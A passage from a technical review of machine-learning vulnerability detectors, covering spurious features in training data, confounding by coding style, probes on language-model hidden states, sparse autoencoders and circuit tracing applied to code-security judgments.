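| Detector | Buffer size: verdict kept, flaw preserved | Buffer size: verdict changed, flaw removed | Double free: verdict kept, flaw preserved | Double free: verdict changed, flaw removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
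| DeepWuKong | 99% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| ReVeal | 100% | 0% | 95% | 31% |
| DeepDFA | 98% | 0% | 94% | 17% |
| LineVul | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 100% | 0% | 64% | 92% |

A detector that ignored the edited numbers would pass every preserving test and fail every eliminating one, as LineVul did for every type of flaw. The low 2% figure is therefore not evidence that the detectors understood the flaws. Das and colleagues also combine both tests into a satisfaction rate, the share of all edits that got the right response. For array accesses without a lower-bound check, LineVul scored 86% to 87% without changing any verdicts, which was possible only because there were far more preserving edits than eliminating ones.

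The framework also tests spurious features by making edits that never affect the flaw. Renaming identifiers lowered LineVul's precision by 67.69 percentage points but its recall by only 0.35, so the detector must have started to flag safe functions. A likely reason is that names in SARD can reveal the label. SARD includes the Juliet test suite, where names ending in `_bad` mark vulnerable functions and names such as `goodG2B1` mark safe ones. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced these names before training on Juliet. If LineVul's data still contained them, they would explain both results. The detector would still flag a repaired function called `_bad`, and it would lose evidence that a function is safe when renaming removed the word `good`.

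Das and colleagues traced another spurious feature to the data. In 326 SARD files, the repair adds a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`, so a detector could learn that such conditions mean safe code. When they inserted `if(0==1) return;` at the start of each function, recall fell by 29 points for DeepWuKong and 21 for ReVeal.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Inserting an empty print statement also lowered ReVeal's recall by 18 points, so any added statement may affect it. The print statement barely affected DeepWuKong, but that model's input includes only control and data dependencies, which the statement doesn't change. An ordinary harmless condition would have been a better control. ReVeal was also sensitive to both edits on code from FFmpeg and QEMU, whose developers have little reason to write impossible conditions. If the researchers retrained ReVeal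 on that code, SARD's repairs can't fully explain this sensitivity.

### Measuring confounding

Coding style can predict the label without affecting security. If one project supplies most of the vulnerable functions and indents its code in an unusual way, the indentation becomes evidence. Imgrund and colleagues call such features confounders and estimate how a detector would perform if they no longer carried information about the label. Their method produces variants of each test function that behave the same but differ in layout, names or control flow, and averages the detector's predictions over them:

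P(Y | do(C)) ≈ Σₐ P(Y | C, A = a) · P(a)

Y is the label, C the part of the code that determines whether there is a flaw, and A the style. The notation do(C) means that the calculation breaks the link between C and A that exists in the data. A language model estimates the weights P(a), so variants that look more like ordinary code count for more. The confounding effect is the relative change in a performance measure M:

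c = [ Σₐ M(f on variant a) · P(a) − M(f on original code) ] / M(f on original code)

A value near zero means that style makes little difference. The researchers trained and tested on Big-Vul and used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing scores 50%. They call the accuracy of the averaged predictions causal accuracy:

| Test code | ReVeal | CodeT5+ | LineVul | LineVul trained on normalized code |
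|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6% | 94.6% | 93.1% | 83.6% |
| Reformatted in Google's style | 63.5% | 59.2% | 59.0% | 68.4% |
| Reformatted, with random variable names | 62.3% | 50.7% | 50.4% | 55.8% |
| Causal accuracy | 64.2% | 59.1% | 58.7% | 67.5% |

When causal accuracy is the first term of the formula, c is about −0.37 for LineVul and +0.01 for ReVeal. The loss from reformatting is especially informative because compilers ignore layout, so reformatting removes no information about the flaw. Replacing names with random ones is a harsher test because a name such as `len` can legitimately help a reader find a missing check.

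LineVul lost less accuracy on reformatted test code when it was trained on code in one uniform style. Its accuracy still fell from 83.6% to 68.4%, so the uniform style didn't remove every spurious feature. This version also did better on new code, scoring 64% on a separate collection of functions from Chromium and Debian, while the ordinary version scored 50%, no better than guessing.

LineVul's results also differ between the two datasets. When Das and colleagues trained it on SARD, changes to indentation lowered its precision by less than half a point, while renaming caused a large drop. On Big-Vul, layout alone accounted for more than 30 points. The edits were not the same, but the same type of detector evidently learned different spurious features from each dataset.

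### Reducing code to what keeps the verdict

In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja and colleagues (2020) shrink a vulnerable program as far as they can, keeping each cut only if the detector's prediction stays the same. The Delta Debugging algorithm speeds this up by trying large cuts before small ones. The researchers then check whether the smallest version still contains the original flaw.

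Their measure, signal-aware recall, counts a detection only if the flaw survives the reduction. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 vulnerable programs, but the flaw survives in only 40 of those 90. Its ordinary recall is 90% and its signal-aware recall is 40%. If a detector still reports a vulnerability when only the `printf` line of `greet` remains, it did not need the copy to flag the program.

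A surviving flaw is weaker evidence. If a detector reacts only to `strcpy`, the reduction would keep the call, and if the reduced code has to compile, it would also keep the declaration of the sixteen-character buffer. The detector would then appear to have found the overflow. There may also be more than one smallest version. With two interchangeable copies, for example, the order of the cuts determines which one remains.

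### Labels that depend on code elsewhere

Ding and colleagues' objection that a function alone may not determine its label also applies to what a detector learns. A training set might contain 100 functions that do exactly what the vulnerable `greet` does. For 60 of them, the rest of the program passes in unchecked input, and for the other 40 it checks the length first. If the labels reflect the real danger, the best a detector can do using only the shared operations is to output 0.6 for all 100 and be right 60% of the time.

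Now suppose the two groups of programs use different naming styles. The names in a function then show which group it comes from, and therefore whether its program checks its input. A detector that uses the names could classify all 100 functions correctly. Cleaning the labels wouldn't stop the detector from learning to rely on names, because the labels are already accurate in this example. Adding more single functions from the same programs would reinforce that reliance. To prevent it, the designers would have to give the detector the callers' code too, or exclude functions that can't be judged alone.

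### Training on counterfactual pairs

If a detector relies on spurious features because they predict the label in its training data, pairs of functions that differ mainly in the flaw should make those features less useful. Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, tested this on functions from PrimeVul associated with improper input validation. They asked GPT-4o-mini to make a minimal edit to each function that would reverse its label. After removing failed attempts, they had 13,778 original functions and as many rewritten ones, and trained the graph detector Devign on different mixtures of the two. The test set contained both versions of each function. The table shows four of the eleven mixtures:

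| Original / rewritten training code | Accuracy | Both in pair correct | Pair labels reversed | Distance between class explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.00061 |
| 60% / 40% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.00010 |
| 50% / 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.00160 |
| 0% / 100% | 79.9% | 41.5% | 0.4% | 0.00099 |

The gain in accuracy is very large, but the pairs contain a new spurious feature. Only 429 of the 13,778 original functions were vulnerable, so in about 97% of the pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote the vulnerable version. If the test set has the same composition, a detector could reach about 97% accuracy just by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's edits.

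The detector trained on equal shares came close to that pattern. The one trained on a 60/40 mixture reversed no pairs, so it can't rely on authorship alone. Egea and colleagues balanced the classes in training by repeating examples, which should make authorship less useful. But they had only a few hundred original vulnerable functions to repeat, few enough for a network to memorize. Separate results for the test pairs whose vulnerable version is the original would help settle the question.

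The importance scores did not improve with accuracy. Egea and colleagues used an explainer called Illuminati and measured the distance between the average scores for vulnerable and benign functions, assuming that a larger distance means clearer reasoning. The most accurate detector had a smaller distance than the one trained without rewritten code. The variation in scores within each class hardly changed. Egea and colleagues emphasize the 50/50 mixture, which had the largest distance, but the detector trained only on rewritten code had the second-largest and was much less accurate. The measure may be the problem, because it averages scores across functions whose nodes don't correspond to each other.

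They also give one example in which the explanation seems to improve. In a function that uses an unchecked number to look up a name, the original detector's importance scores depended heavily on `EPERM`, a standard error code. After training on the 50/50 mixture, the scores depended more on the table of names, `profile_mode_names`. This is only one function, and the test measures how removing a node changes the scores of other nodes, not how it changes the verdict.

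### The format of the code and the wording of the prompt

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on about 3,100 C and C++ examples from Juliet and tested it on Java programs. It wrongly flagged 86.6% of the safe programs as vulnerable, up from 76.3% before fine-tuning. Training on about 70,700 examples raised the rate to 100%. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized function names and typical phrases from the vulnerable training code that also occur in safe Java code.

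When the model trained on 3,100 examples received syntax trees of the same Java programs, it flagged 58.3% of the safe ones. A syntax tree contains the program's structure and most of its names, but in a longer, nested form. Recall also fell, from 94.8% to 72.3%. The gap between recall and the false-positive rate widened only from 8 to 14 percentage points, so most of the change came from the model flagging fewer programs overall, whether safe or vulnerable. Python programs gave similar results, with the false-positive rate falling from 85.8% to 55.4%. For a second model, Llama 3.1-8B, the rate on Java fell only from 98.3% to 90.5%.

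Syntax trees are not inherently a better format. Given trees, Qwen3-8B flagged 99.9% of the safe Java programs before fine-tuning and 99.5% after fine-tuning on trees. Chen and colleagues think the model learned new spurious features from the structure of the trees during this training. Their experiment supports the idea that the original detector depended on the form of the text, but it doesn't show which phrases were responsible.

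Prompted language models can also respond to text outside the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and changed only the context. The prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, described the task in reassuring or alarming terms, or reported that an earlier scan had found the code safe or vulnerable. Average susceptibility, which compares verdicts under the reassuring and alarming versions, was 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier scan result and 18.4% for the author.

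Recall and the false-positive rate moved by nearly equal amounts, and precision hardly changed. The context therefore mostly affected how readily the models flagged code, much as the change to syntax trees did. Models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without finding the real flaw, although a ten-word limit on explanations may have hidden some correct reasoning. Flaws that require reasoning about the program's behaviour were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as flaws with an obvious surface pattern.

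Shahriar and colleagues connect these effects to the human-written text on which language models train, but their experiment varies the prompts, not the training data. Some shift is reasonable, because an earlier scan is evidence if the scanner is reliable, and the developer's experience would be too if junior developers really wrote more vulnerable code. But a model that can read the code should depend less on such hints. An explanation that scores only the code tokens would miss the hints' influence.

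### Why the same data can produce different computations

A likelihood ratio explains why a token was worth learning and predicts where it will mislead the detector, but it doesn't determine how the network uses the token. Suppose `ctx_priv` always appears with a second harmless name, `dev_priv`, in the training data. In a simple model that adds up token weights, the two weights need to total 2.10, but any split fits the training data equally well. One model could put all the weight on the first name and another could divide it evenly. They would give the same score to every training function but different scores to a new function that contains only one of the names. A deep network has many more ways to produce the same output.

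Imgrund and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+ and LineVul on the same functions, and both models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the coding style changed. But when the researchers used first-layer attention to find the vulnerable line, reformatting the code in LLVM's style raised the share of functions in which the top-ranked line was vulnerable from 38.7% to 43.7% for CodeT5+ and lowered it from 40.3% to 35.9% for LineVul. The models have different architectures and had different earlier training, so the fine-tuning data alone did not determine how they processed the code.

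The attention scores also stayed the same despite large differences in what the model had learned from its training data. When the lines were ranked by CodeT5+'s first-layer attention, a vulnerable line came first in 38.7% of the original functions, whether the model had trained on the original code, on code in a uniform style or on code already split into tokens. Its accuracy at classifying those functions was 94.6%, 83.2% and 59.5% respectively.

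Chen and colleagues found that even a token that stays in the input can lose its effect. Forty of their safe Java programs contain `AES/GCM`, the name of a strong encryption setting. Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged 10% of these programs when they were given as text and 47.5% when they were given as syntax trees, although the name appears unchanged in both. The overlap in tokens between languages explained only about 1% of the variation in how strongly different types of flaw responded to the change of format, and the share of tokens that survive in the tree explained only about 4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better prediction will probably require examining the model's internals.

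## What can be read from a model's hidden layers

A language model may hold information about a vulnerability that its answers don't reflect. Researchers look for this information by training probes on the model's hidden states, and in several recent studies the probes distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code better than the model's answers did. But finding information in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it.

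### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run labeled functions through the model and record the hidden states at one layer. Each token has its own hidden state, so they reduce these to one vector *h* by averaging them, taking the largest value in each dimension, or keeping only the last token's state. A linear probe has the same form as the final layer of a classifier, σ(W·h + b), and training changes only W and b, not the model's weights. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers and test each probe on functions it hasn't seen.

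*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) probed three sizes of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder in this way, using the last token's state. The linear probes classified 69%, 79% and 82% of functions correctly. When asked whether the code was vulnerable, the models were correct for only 51%, 49% and 40%, even though the prompt described the type of vulnerability and gave four labeled examples. The 40% is for the largest model, which often gave no usable answer.

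These probes had more training examples than the prompts did, but only about 50 to 150 for each type of vulnerability. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and with more numbers than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training examples is meaningless. Researchers can check for memorization with a control task, in which they train the probe on arbitrary labels and see how well it does. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, prefer linear probes partly because larger probes can memorize such labels and a complex probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

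### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. For example, the crude toy detector from earlier has an output that depends only on s, which is 1 if the code contains `strcpy`. Its hidden state might also contain c, which is 1 if there is a length check. A probe with weights of 10 for s and −10 for c, and a constant of −5, gives the vulnerable version of `greet` a 0.99 probability of being vulnerable and the repaired version 0.01. The probe classifies both correctly, but setting c to zero inside the detector would never change the detector's output.

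Hidden states can also distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version while being little help in classifying a function on its own. Melo and colleagues studied eight models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired C functions. At each layer, they computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the repaired functions from that of the vulnerable ones. In 87% to 88% of the pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its repair. But when a probe classified functions individually, its AUROC, the chance that a random vulnerable function scores above a random repaired one, was at most 0.648, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

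The two results are compatible because functions differ from each other far more than a function differs from its repaired version. If scores follow a normal distribution and every repair lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the probe ranks every pair correctly, but its AUROC is only 0.64.

The direction may also have little to do with security. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect code changes in general, because one member of each pair is always the edited version. Pairs of code samples from before and after harmless rewrites would test this, but few datasets of such pairs exist for C.

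In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested linear probes on six models, using 1,000 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repair. The probes scored the vulnerable function higher in 81% to 82% of pairs. The models' written verdicts favored the correct function in 50% to 57%, counting ties as coin flips. Comparing the model's probability of answering "yes" for each function gave 45% to 55%, so a misplaced threshold alone does not explain the weak verdicts.

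In pairs of equal length, the probe was right in 78% of cases. A simple method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight was right in 64%, which means much of the probe's advantage over guessing didn't require a language model. Cichoń and Dmitruk also found that the probe's signal tracks code that the patch adds. The probe may be detecting a real length check, but a probe that recognizes any added check would rank many of the same pairs correctly.

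### REVA's probe

REVA, the detector by Lbath and Amini, applies a more elaborate probe to functions from PrimeVul. The results are preliminary and date from October 2026. The system works in four steps:

1. It builds a prompt from the function and facts about the surrounding program, including its likely attackers' inputs, warnings from a static analysis tool, and the places that call the function. The median prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which 601 are code.
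2. The language model processes the prompt in one forward pass and writes no text. The pass stops at the deepest of four evenly spaced layers, which lie between 38% and 85% of the way through the model.
3. REVA keeps the hidden states of the function's own tokens at those four layers and discards the rest.
4. A probe with eight attention heads combines these states into one risk score.

An attention probe learns which hidden states to weight most. In its simplest form, each head has a trained vector q and calculates:

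αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

h = Σ αᵢ·hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i and αᵢ is its weight. REVA's probe has 0.57 million parameters. It is trained to label functions correctly and to score a vulnerable function above its benign counterpart, but in use it scores each function separately.

REVA reached 60.0% accuracy on PrimeVul's test set with the language model GLM-5.3-Flash (95% confidence interval 57.8% to 62.2%), and 58.9% and 59.5% with two other models. When Lbath and Amini gave the same models the same prompts and asked for a verdict, accuracy was 7.4 to 8.7 points lower, close to guessing. The gap reflects both the direct access REVA's probe has to the hidden states and its training on thousands of labeled pairs.

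With GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe labeled both functions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and got both wrong in 2.3%. In the other 75.4%, it gave both functions the same label. When it gave them different labels, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with about three in four for VulTriage on the same model. Lbath and Amini think this suggests the probe captures the vulnerability itself and not surface features that both versions share.

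But the probe could also be recognizing code that repairs add, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe did, especially since REVA's training rewards ranking the two versions. Inserting a useless length check, as in the control test for `greet`, would show whether REVA's score depends on what the check does.

Most of what the probe learned carries over to new projects. Cross-validation accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points when no project appeared in both the training and evaluation data. Test accuracy was about 6 points lower than cross-validation accuracy, a gap Lbath and Amini attribute to the test set's newer code. Removing the extra facts from the prompt and leaving only the function itself lowered accuracy on validation data by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

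### Whether the evidence lies in a few tokens

Accuracy on validation data with another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, fell by 4.2 points when Lbath and Amini replaced the attention weights with a plain average. They take this as a sign that the evidence of a vulnerability lies in a few tokens. This is plausible, because averaging over 601 tokens reduces a signal in just one of them to 1/601 of its strength.

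However, attention could also help by giving less weight to a large group of uninformative tokens, such as brackets, and spreading the rest over hundreds of others. It can also combine eight different weighted averages. A better measure is the effective number of tokens, 1/Σαᵢ², which shows how concentrated the weights are. It is 601 if all 601 tokens have equal weight, and about 4 if one token has half the weight and the others share the rest equally. Lbath and Amini don't report this measure.

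Even highly concentrated weights would describe the probe rather than the language model, because Lbath and Amini added the probe and trained it separately. The language model's own attention heads calculate different weights, and its verdict was close to guessing. A token that is useful to the probe may have no influence on that verdict.

As with raw attention scores, a high weight on one position may also reflect information from other tokens. In the repaired `greet`, a probe could put all its weight on `strcpy` and still depend on the size of `buf` and the length check, which come earlier in the code. Yu and colleagues' probes read only the last position and were right in 69% to 82% of cases. The last token is unlikely to be the evidence itself, so the model has probably collected information there from the rest of the code.

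*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) provides some evidence that strong signals at particular positions may matter. Wiryadi trained probes on Python functions and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. For five models, the probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repair in 61% to 67% of cases. For each model, the best way to combine the tokens was to take the largest values, either across the function or across windows of 16 tokens, rather than to average them. But this method takes the maximum in each dimension separately, so the combined vector can still draw on many tokens.

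Researchers could test the inference directly by keeping the tokens with the most weight, replacing the rest of the function, and recalculating the hidden states. If REVA's score stays the same, the evidence is in those few tokens. If it changes, the probe was using information that their hidden states had picked up from the rest of the function.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for one property that researchers choose in advance. It is hard to tell what else a hidden state contains because its individual numbers rarely have a single meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) give the example of a neuron that might respond to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text.

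The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions. For example, a hidden state with two numbers can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with a strength of 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. If the model ignores negative readings, only the active feature's reading remains. This works well as long as few features are active at once, but each of the two numbers helps represent more than one feature.

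A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It is a second network that rewrites the hidden state x as a much longer list of feature activations a, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list. Tahimic and Cheng give the formulas for a common version:

a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The first part of the loss measures how much the reconstruction x̂ differs from the original. The second part is the number of active features multiplied by λ. Each feature's row in W_dec is its direction in the hidden state.

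This loss has no term for security. Suppose a feature adds a component of length m to the hidden state, at right angles to all the others. Each time the feature is active, including it in the list removes m² from the error and adds a penalty of λ. If m² is smaller than λ, the loss is lower when the feature is left out. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a detector with its own sparse autoencoder, warns that training for reconstruction tends to discard vulnerability signals because they are faint and rare. A dictionary of features can therefore lack a vulnerability feature even if the hidden state contains one.

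### Features for bugs and correct code

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used existing sparse autoencoders for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They selected the features whose activations differed most between buggy and repaired Java functions:

Δⱼ = (1/N) Σ |aⱼ(buggy) − aⱼ(repaired)|

The sum runs over N pairs of functions. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were then trained on the selected features. Their best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java with Gemma 2B, 0.76 on Defects4J with GPT-2 Small and 0.67 on a version of HumanEval with Gemma 2B. These were higher than the scores of two fine-tuned transformers, GraphCodeBERT and ModernBERT.

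The scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the functions are buggy, so calling every function buggy would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as the best result on HumanEval. GitBug-Java has only 90 suitable bugs, which leaves 36 functions in the test set. The study tried many combinations of layer and number of features, and with so few test functions, some will score well by luck. It didn't include a probe trained on the original hidden states for comparison, so it isn't clear that the autoencoders helped.

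The features seem to represent ordinary code constructs. Feature 6111 in GPT-2 Small was most active where a function joins pieces of text into a database address. The bug is a slash that the function adds even when there is no database name. The repaired version also joins text, so the feature seems to mark the joining rather than the bug. Feature 1987 in Gemma 2B marked tokens in conditional statements. The selection formula helps explain why such features were selected, because it ignores the direction of each difference. A feature that rises by 1 in half of the repairs and falls by 1 in the other half gets a high Δ of 1, although its average change is zero. The researchers also warn that sparse autoencoders can produce features that look meaningful even when the language model is untrained.

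Tahimic and Cheng looked for features that predict whether Gemma-2-2b will solve a Python problem. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The best feature for predicting incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821, while the best for predicting correct code had a score of 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

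The model's low success rate explains much of this difference. It solved 29.9% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would give an F1 of about 0.824, slightly better than the feature for incorrect code. Predicting success every time would give 0.46, slightly worse than the feature for correct code. AUROC doesn't depend on the success rate in this way, and both features had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

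Tahimic and Cheng interpreted the features by examining which tokens each one makes the model more likely to write. For the error feature, these included `None` and several foreign-language tokens. The feature for correct code seemed to concern formatting. This method shows what a feature promotes in the output, which may differ from what activates it in the prompt.

They also tested whether changing a feature affects the code. Adding a direction associated with correct code to the hidden state fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. In 1,000 problems, that would fix about 28 solutions and break about 44. When they prevented the model from writing this direction into its hidden states, 83.6% of the correct solutions failed, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated direction. The model often wrote only comments or nothing, so it may need the direction to produce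 any code. The direction also came from a different feature than the two used for prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that the predictive features influence the code.

### Comparing probes with switched-off attention heads

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) compared probing and intervention on the same parts of a model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write Python code and collected safe and vulnerable answers for five types of vulnerability. Probes on whole layers distinguished safe from vulnerable answers with 71% to 87% accuracy. Yan and Yao also trained a probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads.

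They then switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero. For each pair of answers, they measured how strongly the model favored the safe one:

δ = L(safe answer) − L(vulnerable answer)

L is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer. A head's causal effect is the average change in δ when the head is turned off. If δ falls, the head was making safe code more likely.

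The ranking of heads by probe accuracy was unrelated to their ranking by causal effect. For every type of vulnerability, the correlation was between −0.072 and 0.072 and was not statistically significant. Among the 256 heads with the best probes, the head with the largest causal effect ranked between about 64th and 250th in probe accuracy. This is roughly what we would expect if probe accuracy had no bearing on causal effect.

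Yan and Yao tested only those 256 heads, so the other 768 might show a different pattern. For path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so the ranking of the heads may be mostly noise. Switching off one head at a time can also miss interchangeable heads, just as deleting one token at a time misses interchangeable tokens.

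The choice of heads made a practical difference when the researchers tried to make the model write safer code. They added a "safe" direction to the outputs of selected heads and measured the share of answers that a static analysis tool flagged as vulnerable:

| Type of vulnerability | Unchanged model | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% |
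| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |

For cross-site scripting, choosing heads by causal effect worked much better than choosing them by probe, but for unsafe deserialization the difference was only two answers out of 51. Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strength of the change separately for each method, using the same questions on which they report results. Changing heads chosen by causal effect also affected a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but for that model they don't report a comparison with heads chosen by probe.

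Yu and colleagues' results also show that a good probe doesn't reliably identify what controls the output. Whenever their probe detected a risk, they shifted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B along the direction the probe uses to separate the two classes. The share of secure code rose from 76.8% to 84.3%. But when they shifted the hidden states the opposite way to make the code less secure, the share also rose, to 80.4%. The second test differed in that it combined the directions for all types of vulnerability, and Yu and colleagues suspect that these partly cancelled out. When they used the difference between class averages as the direction instead, the results were as expected, with 84.0% secure code when they pushed toward security and 75.5% when they pushed away from it. Yan and Yao likewise found that the difference between averages worked better than the probe's direction.

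These interventions concern writing code, which is a different task from judging it. During writing, a head may make `yaml.safe_load` more likely than the riskier `yaml.load` only because the safer call is common in similar programs. That head may play no part when the model reads a finished function to decide whether it is vulnerable. To study detection, researchers would need to switch off heads while the model judges a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and measure how the gap between the two probabilities changes. Circuit tracing extends this kind of experiment from single heads to the connections between them.

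## Tracing the computation from tokens to verdict

A full internal explanation of a verdict would include the features that each token activates, the components that carry those features to the output, and interventions that change the verdict as predicted. For the repaired `greet`, the features might represent a copy into a buffer and a length check, and an attention head might bring information about the check to the position of the copy. If this explanation is right, suppressing the length-check feature should make the model classify the repaired function as vulnerable, while suppressing a feature for a check on an unrelated variable should change little.

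*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a cycle of decomposition, description and validation for explaining how a network computes its output. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by intervening. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the proposal. Probes and sparse autoencoders help with the first two steps, but they don't show how one feature leads to another. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to trace those connections.

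### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token with thousands of neurons. Superposition makes those neurons hard to interpret, so the researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, that uses sparse features instead. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

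In the version the paper favours, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ₗ · xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec,ₖ→ₗ · aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the hidden state at layer l, aˡ contains the feature activations there, and ŷˡ is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP output. Training reduces the prediction error and penalizes active features.

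A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLP layers. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement with the largest transcoder (10 million features) gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Matching on half of the prompts is not enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two corrections. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token, and they hold the attention weights and normalization factors at the values the original model computed. The local model then produces exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt. The corrections also make the connections between features linear, so a feature's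 total input is a sum.

The next step is to draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from node s to node t has the value:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection for this prompt. Suppose that in the vulnerable `greet`, a feature for the copy has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for danger. The edge is 1.0, and the danger feature switches on. In the repaired version, a feature for the length check has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of −0.8, which adds −1.2. The total falls to −0.2, and the danger feature stays off.

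Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges that enter each node so that they add up to 1, and sum over paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a token supplies 60% of a feature's input and the feature supplies 50% of the output's input, that path has a strength of 0.3. Pruning removes the nodes with the least total influence on the output. With the default settings, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

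The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The last step is to change features inside the original and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skips Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

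This is much stronger evidence than a drop in confidence. Almost any damage can lower a model's confidence in "Austin", but unrelated damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the cases they report are successes, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The study of Gemma-2-2b

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that builds attribution graphs for openly available models. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) applied this software to vulnerability detection. The researchers describe their work as the first systematic study of the circuits involved. They used Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, 26 layers and 8 attention heads per layer, without fine-tuning it. They took 236 vulnerable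 and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul.

To find important attention heads, they compared the functions that the model had classified correctly. Each head received the score:

I = (m_vul − m_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vul)

Here m is the average of the head's largest attention weight and H is the entropy of its attention, which is low if the head concentrates on a few tokens and high if it spreads attention evenly. A negative score means the head's attention is sharper on safe functions. The five scores largest in magnitude were all negative, from −0.49 for L5-H2 (head 2 in layer 5) to −0.41 for L0-H2.

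Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors". In their account, the heads detect safe patterns such as boundary checks, and the model classifies code as vulnerable when they detect none. This would explain how the model can identify a vulnerability when the evidence is something missing from the code, such as a check.

They scored MLP neurons in four layers by the difference in average activation:

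S = average activation on vulnerable code − average activation on safe code

The highest scores, about 0.25, were in layer 7, where the researchers selected the top 20 neurons. Finally, they traced a full attribution graph for a buffer overflow in a function with an infinite loop and found that 1,597 of the 9,944 probed nodes (16.1%) were active.

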